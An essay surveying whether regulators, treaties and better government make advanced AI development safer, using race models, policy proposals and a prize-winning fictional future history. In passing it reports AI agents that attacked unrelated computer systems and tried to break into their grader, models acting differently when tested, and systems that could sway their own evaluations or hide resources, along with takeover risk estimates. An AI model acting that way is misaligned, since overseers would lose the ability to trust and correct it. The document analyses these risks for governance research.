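# Whether better institutions and governance can make advanced AI development safer

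## The claim that better institutions make AI safer

AI governance is the study and practice of deciding how people build and use artificial intelligence, including who makes, checks and enforces those decisions. Much of it concerns advanced AI, meaning the most capable systems of their time, others close to that level, and the more capable systems they may lead to. Those successors might include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best human experts at virtually every task. Many researchers, officials and company heads think better institutions would make the development of advanced AI safer.

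An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that shapes decisions, such as a regulator, a company's board, a court or a treaty. Governance is a broader term. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, includes norms, policies and processes in it alongside laws and institutions. Oversight is narrower and means inspection of a developer by someone with both the access to find faults and the power or standing to get them corrected. A regulator that can impose fines but cannot see inside the company, for example, has to guess what is wrong.

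Most of this work addresses the danger that alignment fails. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, attributes this partly to training, because the mathematical goal used there captures only part of what a developer wants. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word, while the developer wants it to give accurate help. Testing does not solve this problem, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes a 2026 case in which a swarm of AI agents at its rival OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated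 to their task and tried to break into the software that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm.

### Why a developer may release a system it has not made safe

Companies in most industries have reasons to make their products safe even if they care only about profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, sort these reasons into market forces, liability law and regulation. They argue that each is weaker for AI than in other industries. Customers can avoid unsafe products only if they can recognise them, and hardly anyone outside the developer can judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing. The paper compares this to a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen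 cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Courts could make the developer pay for such harm, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace an AI system's harm to a particular design choice when model developers, application builders and users all share responsibility.

These reasons for care are weak, and developers have a strong reason to hurry. Testing takes months, and a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. In an AI race, each developer or country fears losing by being slower, and so is tempted to spend less on safety. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, describes the dilemma of a cautious developer, who may cause a catastrophe by going too fast or leave the field to someone less cautious by going too slowly. Even if safe systems took only a tenth more effort to build than unsafe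 ones, some developers would still not make that effort if enough of them were racing.

How far this argument applies depends on how much companies gain by being first. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If that holds for AI, the pressure to cut corners is weaker. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. It assumes that companies seek only profit, which they do not find plausible.

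In 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky (by then at Anthropic) rejects the idea that all developers wish they could slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them. An agreement that everyone can trust would help developers who would slow down if their rivals did, but it would not restrain a developer who is happy to race. That would require someone with the power to compel the developer to slow down.

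### Rules for AI developers, and governments that decide better

"Better institutions" can mean two quite different things, and arguments for one often get borrowed for the other.

One claim is that regulating and inspecting AI developers reduces risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation of this kind. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits; place outside evaluators within companies; limit the use of AI to build better AI; and set a deliberate pace for the whole frontier. A few places have already made some milder rules law, and developers have adopted others voluntarily.

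The other claim is that governments that make better decisions in general would also handle AI better. Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues for this in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. On this view, a government alert enough to respond to newly discovered biological or computer vulnerabilities is also more likely to run quick trials of AI-designed drugs, because both depend on the same staff, legal powers and habits of judgement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise lists better collective decision-making, and the use of AI to improve human decisions, among its priorities. More radical proposals would rebuild government around new methods such as prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

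Evidence that specialist regulators make AI safer is not automatically evidence that better government does, or vice versa. An aviation inspectorate can do excellent work under a mediocre government, and a well-run government can misjudge AI. But the two claims are connected, because someone has to choose the rules that regulators enforce. Watney gives an example of how hard that is. Two or three years ago, the consensus among AI safety researchers was to include writing about alignment in a model's training data, so that the model would understand what people wanted from it. The emerging view is now the opposite, since the same material can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law that required the earlier practice would now be undermining the safety it was meant to improve.

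A serious weakness of the claim about government in general is that institutions change slowly while AI advances quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that in four years AI models went from struggling to write a single sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI developers. It compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. Watney's precedent, the nuclear age, is not very reassuring either. It produced an international inspection agency, test ban treaties and a hotline between Washington and Moscow, but governments had a quarter of a century to create them, and the ban on atmospheric tests came eighteen years after Hiroshima. It is also hard to predict how a general reform, such as a new voting system, would affect a decision about AI that nobody has yet had to face. Rules for developers are more direct, but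 their quality still depends on the government that writes them.

### Four ways an institution could reduce danger

The simplest way institutions can make AI safer is to give outsiders more information about it. Developers know what went into a model, what went wrong along the way and how it did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to change this. Staff from an outside body such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would get access similar to that of employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

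An institution can also change incentives so that a careless choice is worse for whoever makes it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the government require each AI developer to use perhaps 25% of its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) for safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that counted ordinary product research towards that share would be using its own compute to produce results for its competitors. Inspectors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, which the group expects them to find very difficult.

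Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions who should set the incentives. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and argues that regulation steers technology by rewarding some uses and punishing others. But Karpf observes that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow, and objects to leaving its chief executive with so much power.

Better decisions are a separate route to safety, since people with the same facts and incentives can still choose well or badly. Watney expects AI legislation to come in sudden bursts after some shock, as American security law did after the attacks of September 2001. If experts have already drafted and vetted good proposals, legislators can adopt them. Otherwise they will use whatever proposals are available, which may include rules the industry wrote.

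Finally, an institution can slow AI development to allow more time for safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. That would slow an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI does the research that produces better AI. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers use it to work on alignment. He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of capable ones.

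Governing AI is harder across borders, because a developer may move to escape strict rules and a dangerous system can do harm far from where it was built. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) therefore outlines four kinds of international body: one to build expert consensus, one to set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to bring researchers together for joint safety work.

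### How much institutions could achieve

The weakest version of the claim is that institutions help somewhat. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists standards and monitoring among four useful measures, with alignment research, careful AI projects and information security, and says that any of them can improve the odds. This claim is modest but not trivially true, because a rule based on thin evidence can be useless or harmful. Waiting for good evidence, however, may leave society exposed, and Bengio and colleagues call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma".

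A bolder version of the claim is that institutions could remove much of the risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong political will to prevent one and at 75% where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project gives a smaller drop, from 75% to around 40%, for a scheme in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government enforces a limit. Both sets of numbers are informed guesses, and Greenblatt's do not isolate the effect of institutions, because political will also leads to more technical safety work. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into the plans with less political support, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

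The strongest version of the claim is that governance could suffice without a technical solution to alignment. Hardly anyone says this outright. The closest proposal is "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. According to *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher judge it the best of four strategies and find that it depends on the fewest conditions. A halt makes alignment unnecessary only while it lasts, and only if it holds everywhere. In the scenario *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", governments delay superintelligence rather than renounce it. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first.

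Other people would put the effort into technical safety research instead. Wiblin, who conducted the 2025 interview with Karnofsky, summarises one reason: the field has moved on from frustrating conceptual questions, and from merely trying to convince others of the risks, to concrete engineering in which "you'll know if you solved it". A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a trial-and-error approach that could be used without a treaty. Researchers audit a model during training with many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If the failures keep recurring, they change plans.

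The argument also depends on two other conditions. Audits have to catch the fault before the model can do irreversible harm, because people can't learn by trial and error from a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. Somebody also has to be willing to roll back an expensive model while competitors release theirs, which brings back the problem of incentives. So the dispute depends largely on how hard alignment is and how easily people can recover from the first serious failures. If alignment is easy and early failures are small, engineers may manage with little outside help. Karnofsky gives roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless, but still thinks people are running far more risk than they should.

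### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on whether better institutions make AI safer is indirect, because nobody can run the same decade with and without a regulator. Formal models of a race can show whether a rule would change what a rational developer does, given assumptions about its gains and losses, but not whether those assumptions hold. Written scenarios test whether anyone can describe every step from today's world to a safer one, and role-played crises add opponents who push back. A vivid story can also persuade people for bad reasons, so experiments on how scenarios affect judgement are relevant to how far to trust either method.

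Randomised trials give the clearest evidence on whether audits, inspections and decision-making methods change people's behaviour, but in settings far from AI. The histories of aviation, nuclear power and other regulated industries show how oversight works over decades, as companies resist it and inspectors grow complacent. AI developers' conduct is the most direct evidence of how they respond to rules and scrutiny, though the record is short. Surveys can show which institutions experts and the public would trust or support and what they expect from them, but not whether those expectations are right.

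## What models of an AI race say institutions can change

Game theorists model a race by writing down what each competitor wants and can do, then working out what they would choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. These models show which features of a race push developers to cut corners, and a regulator or treaty would have to change those features. The models can't forecast a race to build advanced AI, because nobody has the data to fit them. They also leave out panic and misunderstanding, which race games with human players include.

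### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of an AI race that later work keeps returning to. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

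A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s* and the rival lets it win, the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the rival must make up the gap of 0.2 by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.2, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

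*s* − 0.2 > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > 0.2/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose safety of up to 0.2/*e*, with a maximum of 1, before the rival has a reason to undercut it. This matches the paper's general rule that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. At enmity 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, and at enmity 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

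Institutions could try to increase the lead or reduce enmity. Doubling the lead to 0.4 helps exactly as much as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and a deal between the United States and China like the one in *AI 2040* would have the same purpose. But sharing technology may also shrink the lead. If it halves both the lead and enmity, the leader is no safer than before.

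### A minimum level of safety

The paper doesn't include a legal minimum for safety, but it's easy to add one. Suppose a regulator can stop both teams from going below 0.7. The rival has to be 0.2 less safe than the leader to overtake it, so it can't beat a leader at 0.9. The leader therefore chooses 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to 10%, whether enmity is 1 or 0.5. Both teams end up at the minimum only if they are exactly level, and the chance of disaster is then 30%.

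This depends on the rule binding both teams. If it binds only the leader, a rival with enmity of 0.5 or more lowers its safety level to just under 0.5 and wins. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, which is still lower than with no rule, because the rival only has to beat a leader slowed by the rule. But the team not bound by the rule then has the powerful AI. A country considering strict rules for its own developers has reason to worry about that even if the overall risk falls.

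### Transparency can help or hurt

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the less a team gains by skimping on safety. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
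| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team can then see when a gamble on safety is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance, and a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Without any such knowledge, a team has little reason to think a small cut would be decisive. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

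Inspectors can make a race safer by letting developers see each other's progress, if developers can react to what they see. The teams in the previous model choose only once, so they cannot punish a team that cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only once the best AI gets ahead of safety research. Both firms may hold back because each expects the other to start racing if it does. If they can hide their internal progress, though, a firm that races can build up a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint collapses if this delay is too long. Evaluators placed inside the companies would shorten it. I find this model more relevant to AI developers, because they have been watching and responding to each other's releases for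 years.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which developers publish every capability finding immediately. They slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict the reverse, since evenly matched teams have no lead that would let them take more care over safety. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still win by skimping on safety, whereas Gan's developers share every gain. Gan notes that real publications are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

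### When cooperation is rational

Askell and colleagues start from a simpler game in which two companies each decide whether to develop AI responsibly. Let *p* be the chance, in one company's eyes, that the other will be responsible. The company gets *a* if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the other is, and *d* if neither is. It does better by being responsible if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

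Cooperation is easier when companies trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot when everyone is careful (high *a*), lose little if they are careful and a rival is not (high *b*), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (low *c*), and suffer when everyone is careless (low *d*).

If, for example, *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, a company will be responsible only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be too. A penalty of 1 for carelessness lowers *c* to 2 and *d* to 1, and the threshold falls to one third. A penalty too small to deter a company that expects to be cheated can still be enough, because a company then needs only moderate trust in its rival to be responsible. Once one company visibly takes care, the other has more reason to trust it.

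Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They admit that real companies can be careful to different degrees and may break a vague agreement without meaning to.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most instead of calculating their best move. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and some start out careful and then do whatever their rival did last. Careless developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

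If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones in a short race for a large prize, two careless developers reach the prize sooner than two careful ones and do better on average unless the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But a careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Regulation helps between those two figures, because carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway, and below 33%, safety rules leave them worse off. With more teams, regulation is needed over a wider range of risks. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, careful developers mostly prevail, and close monitoring can do harm by discouraging risks worth taking.

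That lower threshold is questionable because "better off" here means that the developers earn more on average, and the calculation leaves out the public. A 30% risk may be sensible for a developer when only its own investment is at stake, but not when the result could be a catastrophe for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with firms that do calculate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen. Both firms prefer restraint there, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with illustrative numbers, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. This suggests that a modest reward or penalty might be enough to produce restraint in this middle range. When the risk is low, a government would have to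 compel firms to slow down. It might still want to, since the firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster.

Developers act on the risk they believe in. Karnofsky points out that some of them don't believe in the danger, so they may behave as if they were in the low range when they are not. Credible risk assessments could then change their behaviour without any fine.

In *Trust or Check?*, a 2026 model of AI users and developers, unsafe development can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak. It is less clear whether weak regulation is worse than none. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes an earlier model in which weak safety regulation backfired. It attributes that result to the way the earlier model simplified costs and competition, and does not find the effect itself.

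### Limiting speed compared with requiring safety work

Gan's model also compares policies. In it, three developers decide how much compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Its starting point, an 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe, comes from the AI Futures Project's guesses.

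| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three developers race | 75% |
| One developer holds back, the others respond | 57% |
| Every developer must spend 25% of compute on safety | 54% |
| One speed limit for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| One speed limit for all, with no cap on the delay | 6% |

The third row is relevant to the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve perhaps 25% of compute for safety research. In the model, developers respond by raising the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers and cancels part of the benefit. The model probably overstates this effect, because its developers earn nothing from customers during the race. It also leaves out the proposal's requirement to publish the results. Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, in which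 six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limits on speed.

In Gan's model, developers acting together would accept another month's delay if it cut the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing developer would require a cut of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others, and about 7.5 because it wants to win the commercial prize. On these figures, institutions should focus on reducing the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would share extraordinary profits widely. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce a fast race, and that choice largely determines how much of the difference the model attributes to the prize.

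The 6% figure warrants even more caution, because it requires developers to cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute, close to a halt, and to keep this up until the period has lasted 69 months. It also assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing, with each year of research cutting the later danger by almost two thirds. Without that learning, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a joint rule would not slow anyone down. So the case for slowing down depends on what researchers would do with the time, as Amodei also says. Models are of little help in predicting this, because most assume a rate of progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations.

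The number of competitors matters too. Gan's figure falls to 53% with two developers and rises to 81% with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help in some of the cases the paper models.

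### Regulatory capture

In the models so far, the regulator is a fixed rule that works as intended. Real regulators have their own interests and may come to serve the industry they oversee, which is called regulatory capture. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, a rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies while costing each citizen very little, so the companies lobby and most citizens don't. Regulators also rely on companies for information, and their staff may hope to work at those companies later. AI regulation seems especially vulnerable to capture because a few rich developers employ many of the people who understand the technology.

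A captured regulator may enforce the rules loosely for everyone, or it may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In the first case, if the regulator in the two-team example passes systems with safety of 0.4 as though they met the 0.7 minimum, the leader chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 40%. The second case matches a concern Fudenberg and Koh mention, from critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms. Having fewer competitors makes the race safer in most of these models, but race models don't include the resulting higher prices and concentration of power, which is close to what Karpf objects to.

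Capture may also be weaker than Stigler's theory suggests, because both teams gain from the 0.7 minimum at enmity 0.5. Even the team that loses the race gains, since the winner's AI is much less likely to cause a disaster. Developers who understand this should want a strict rule. Each would still like a quiet exemption for itself, so they are likely to put more pressure on enforcement and exemptions than on the rule itself.

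Some models treat regulators as players too. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and users can decide whether to trust AI systems based on the regulators' reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that in earlier work by the same researchers, regulation was effective only if users based their trust in developers on how well regulators did their job. This supports publishing regulators' records. But publishing them does less to protect people who never use the product and could still be harmed by it, because they aren't customers the developer could lose.

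### Overseers who understand less than the system they oversee

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers overseers who, unlike a captured regulator, couldn't do their job even if they wanted to, because the system is far more capable than they are. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled can roughly understand each other.

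The paper sets six conditions for giving an AI system authority:

- **Legitimacy:** people can understand and assess the reasons for its decisions.
- **Accountability:** they can question it and impose penalties.
- **Corrigibility:** they can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** it has no unchecked power over them, even if it never abuses it.
- **Subsidiarity:** it decides only what bodies closer to the people cannot.
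- **Resilience:** the rest of government can carry on if it fails.

Rost applies these to a superintelligence with limited legal authority, such as checking that countries keep a treaty, and finds that four fail because of how the arrangement is structured. Citizens couldn't follow its reasoning, and a legal right to overrule it would do little to constrain something so much more capable. Its successes would tempt governments to give it more and more tasks, and everything would depend on a single system. Rost thinks better design might solve the last two problems, with courts enforcing the limits of its authority and several systems checking each other, but that the first two would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress.

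The safeguards could also fail together, which is more troubling. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. But when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, they can't judge how well it is doing, and every check depends on that judgment.

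One objection is that the result was inevitable, because Rost took the conditions from democratic theories that require citizens to understand their rulers. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, so the test isn't rigged. This only partly answers the objection, since a test can distinguish central banks from sentencing software and still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass.

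A bigger problem is that the argument only partly applies to regulating AI developers. Rost's superintelligence governs people, so its authority needs to be legitimate, but a regulated AI system has no such authority. The difficulty of judging a system one can't understand does still apply. Rost points out that it already affects language models, since inspectors can read their outputs but can't fully trace their reasoning. Judging a system by its results helps only up to a point, because a capable enough system could influence the measures. Overseers could use other AI systems to help, but they would need some reason to trust those systems.

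For now, though, inspectors deal with companies run by people, whom they can question and fine. Some rules also require very little understanding of the AI itself. To enforce a limit on compute for capability research, an inspector has to know how many chips a developer has and what it is using them for. That is hard, but it doesn't get harder when the model is smarter than the inspector, unless the model is helping to hide the chips.

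## A fictional history in which better government comes first

Race models show how developers respond to a rule, but not how a government comes to adopt a good rule or why rival countries accept it. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, proposes an answer through an invented history in which governments first become much better at making decisions in general, then use that ability to make advanced AI safe.

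### A contest for hopeful futures

Wagner, an aerospace engineer, wrote this history for a worldbuilding contest. Holly Oatley wrote two short stories for the entry, and Diana Gurvich painted a mural. Worldbuilding means inventing a coherent fictional world with its own history and institutions, usually as the background to a novel or film. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened the contest in January 2022. In the announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the organisers complain that the media mostly imagine dystopias, and argue that people can't steer towards a good future that nobody has described. They also wanted ideas for their policy work, new collaborators and better ways of talking about risk.

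According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Each had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045, ideally with two events and one statistic for every year, and two short stories about a day in 2045. They also had to answer questions such as how their world had avoided an AI arms race, and include a piece of art, music or video. The top prize was $20,000, with more for larger teams. Wagner's team won one of the two second prizes.

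The contest rules fixed much of the outcome, including that things went well, and left contestants to choose how that happened. By 2045, AGI had to have existed for at least five years, with AI transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady but uneasy balance of power. The world could not be dystopian or have gone through a major war or other global catastrophe.

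Some people who commented on the announcement thought no plausible story could follow these rules, because superintelligence would arrive soon after AGI and upset any balance of power. One of the organisers replied that a fast takeoff was not certain, since forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the takeoff would last more than 60 months. This is a rather weak defence, because unless people deliberately held the technology back, the rules required something that those forecasters gave a one-in-five chance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre accepts that such powerful AI is hard to reconcile with such a familiar world, and says that contestants were expected to explain how both could be true.

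### From local government to a treaty

Wagner's history starts with a Chinese campaign in 2024 that encourages local governments to automate administration with AI. Most provinces do little more than put their services online, as Estonia has done. A few let AI models adjust certain tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. The experiments go better than expected because even weak AI makes forecasting and planning easier.

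Next, other governments copy them, which starts a race to make better decisions. A city that sees its neighbour growing faster adopts the same methods, and eventually rival superpowers do too. Each reform also makes the next one easier, since a government that trusts its prediction markets may use them to decide how to change its voting system.

The weak point is that the reforms take power from people who can block them. Wagner gives a good example in an episode of *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winning entries. As a student, Wagner would have welcomed a technology that made satellites easy to design, but as a working aerospace engineer, Wagner might petition a senator to stop it. Legislators would have a similar reason to oppose a market that replaced their votes.

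Better government does not prevent the story's AI race. In the 2030s, governments nationalise most of the top research organisations and build AI deep into their armed forces, while paying too little attention to alignment. In 2038 this leads to the "Flash Crash War". AI systems on each side of the South China Sea detect ambiguous manoeuvres by the other and recommend more aggressive positions, which the other side's systems treat as a threat. For about a day, the United States and China each believe that the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. The cause is the speed at which automated systems react to each other, as in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, rather than misalignment. Still, the scare makes the dangers of AI the top concern of leaders and the public.

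Even in this fiction, after fourteen years of improving government, nobody acts on the danger until a near-disaster. The reforms help afterwards, when prediction markets and AI-assisted analysts quickly identify alignment as the problem to solve. That supports a narrower claim than the title suggests, that good institutions respond well to a warning. It also fits Watney's point about preparing AI laws before a shock.

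In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords, which merge the top AI laboratories into a single international Alignment Project. Governments take over chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and protect likely targets such as nuclear command systems. People can still use approved AI through an online interface, but they can't get the hardware or the source code. The Accords also cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, so that no country has to fear falling behind another. Within the Project, several teams try different approaches to alignment and attack each other's work. They hope to build a "limited" superintelligence, not far above human ability, which could help with the next step.

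Rivals agree to all this because none of them can tell who would come out ahead. Wagner borrows the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this somewhat, since its teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capability. But a country that believes it is winning has much less reason to sign, and governments can see roughly whose models and chips are best.

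The merger also has a drawback, because it puts the world's most powerful technology under one authority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Wagner describes some aspects of the story as "almost totalitarian" and others as close to anarchic.

### How futarchy would choose a law

The most radical reform in the story is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and prediction markets choose the policies. Wagner explains the markets using an election as an example. If a share that pays $1 when a candidate wins costs 40 cents, the price implies that the candidate has about a 40% chance. Someone who thinks the real chance is 60% can buy the share, expecting to gain 20 cents on average, and buying pushes up the price. The podcast's host asks why a crowd should be right about something as difficult as economic policy. Wagner replies that in a market, unlike a poll, people who have studied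 the question can bet heavily while others stay out.

In the story, the US Congress no longer passes laws directly. It debates an index that combines measures such as life expectancy, social trust and economic output. Traders then bet on how each proposed law would affect the index, and a law with a positive forecast passes automatically if it is easy to understand and respects people's rights.

Suppose Congress is considering a law that would let inspectors into AI companies. One contract pays a dollar for each point of the index in five years if the law passes, and a second pays the same if the law fails. After the decision, the market refunds all trades in the contract that no longer applies. If the first contract trades at $104 and the second at $101, traders expect the law to add three points, so it passes.

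Voters still have a lot of influence, because the result depends on what the index counts. Suppose traders expect a law to lower the score for economic output by 2 points and raise the score for life expectancy by 4. If the two scores count equally, the index rises by 1 point and the law passes. If output makes up 80% of the index, it falls by 0.8 points and the law fails.

Futarchy has a problem with extreme risks, because traders can collect their winnings only if they survive. For example, a strict AI law might cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 2% but slow growth a little, so that if humanity survives, the index reaches 104 with the law and 105 without it. Traders care only about the futures in which they survive, so the market rejects the law. Yet if extinction counts as zero, the expected index is about 102 with the law and 94.5 without it. A commenter on the Future of Life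 Institute announcement similarly argued that people who expect AGI to change everything have little reason to bet on what happens afterwards.

This matters because people in the story rely on prediction markets to recognise the danger of misaligned AI. Traders could bet on nearer events instead, such as how many serious faults inspectors will find next year, but someone would first have to decide that those events matter. People also dispute whether conditional prices measure a law's effects at all. One reader answered Wagner by citing Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Issues with Futarchy*. The essay advises the effective altruism movement, where much of this debate takes place, not to spend resources on promoting futarchy.

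### Delegated votes, matched donations and experimental cities

Liquid democracy lets people vote themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on. If Ann gives her vote on AI policy to Ben, and Ben gives both votes to an engineer, the engineer casts three votes, including her own. This brings in expertise without requiring everyone to study every question. It could also leave a few celebrities with millions of votes, unless people pay enough attention to take theirs back.

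Quadratic funding is a way to pay for things that benefit a whole community, such as libraries and parks. Few people donate to these, because they can enjoy them whether they give or not. A public fund, usually financed by a land tax in the story, tops up donations according to how many people gave. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with nothing from the fund. Because the fund is limited, it would have to scale these amounts down. It would also need to check identities, since one rich donor could pose as 100 small ones.

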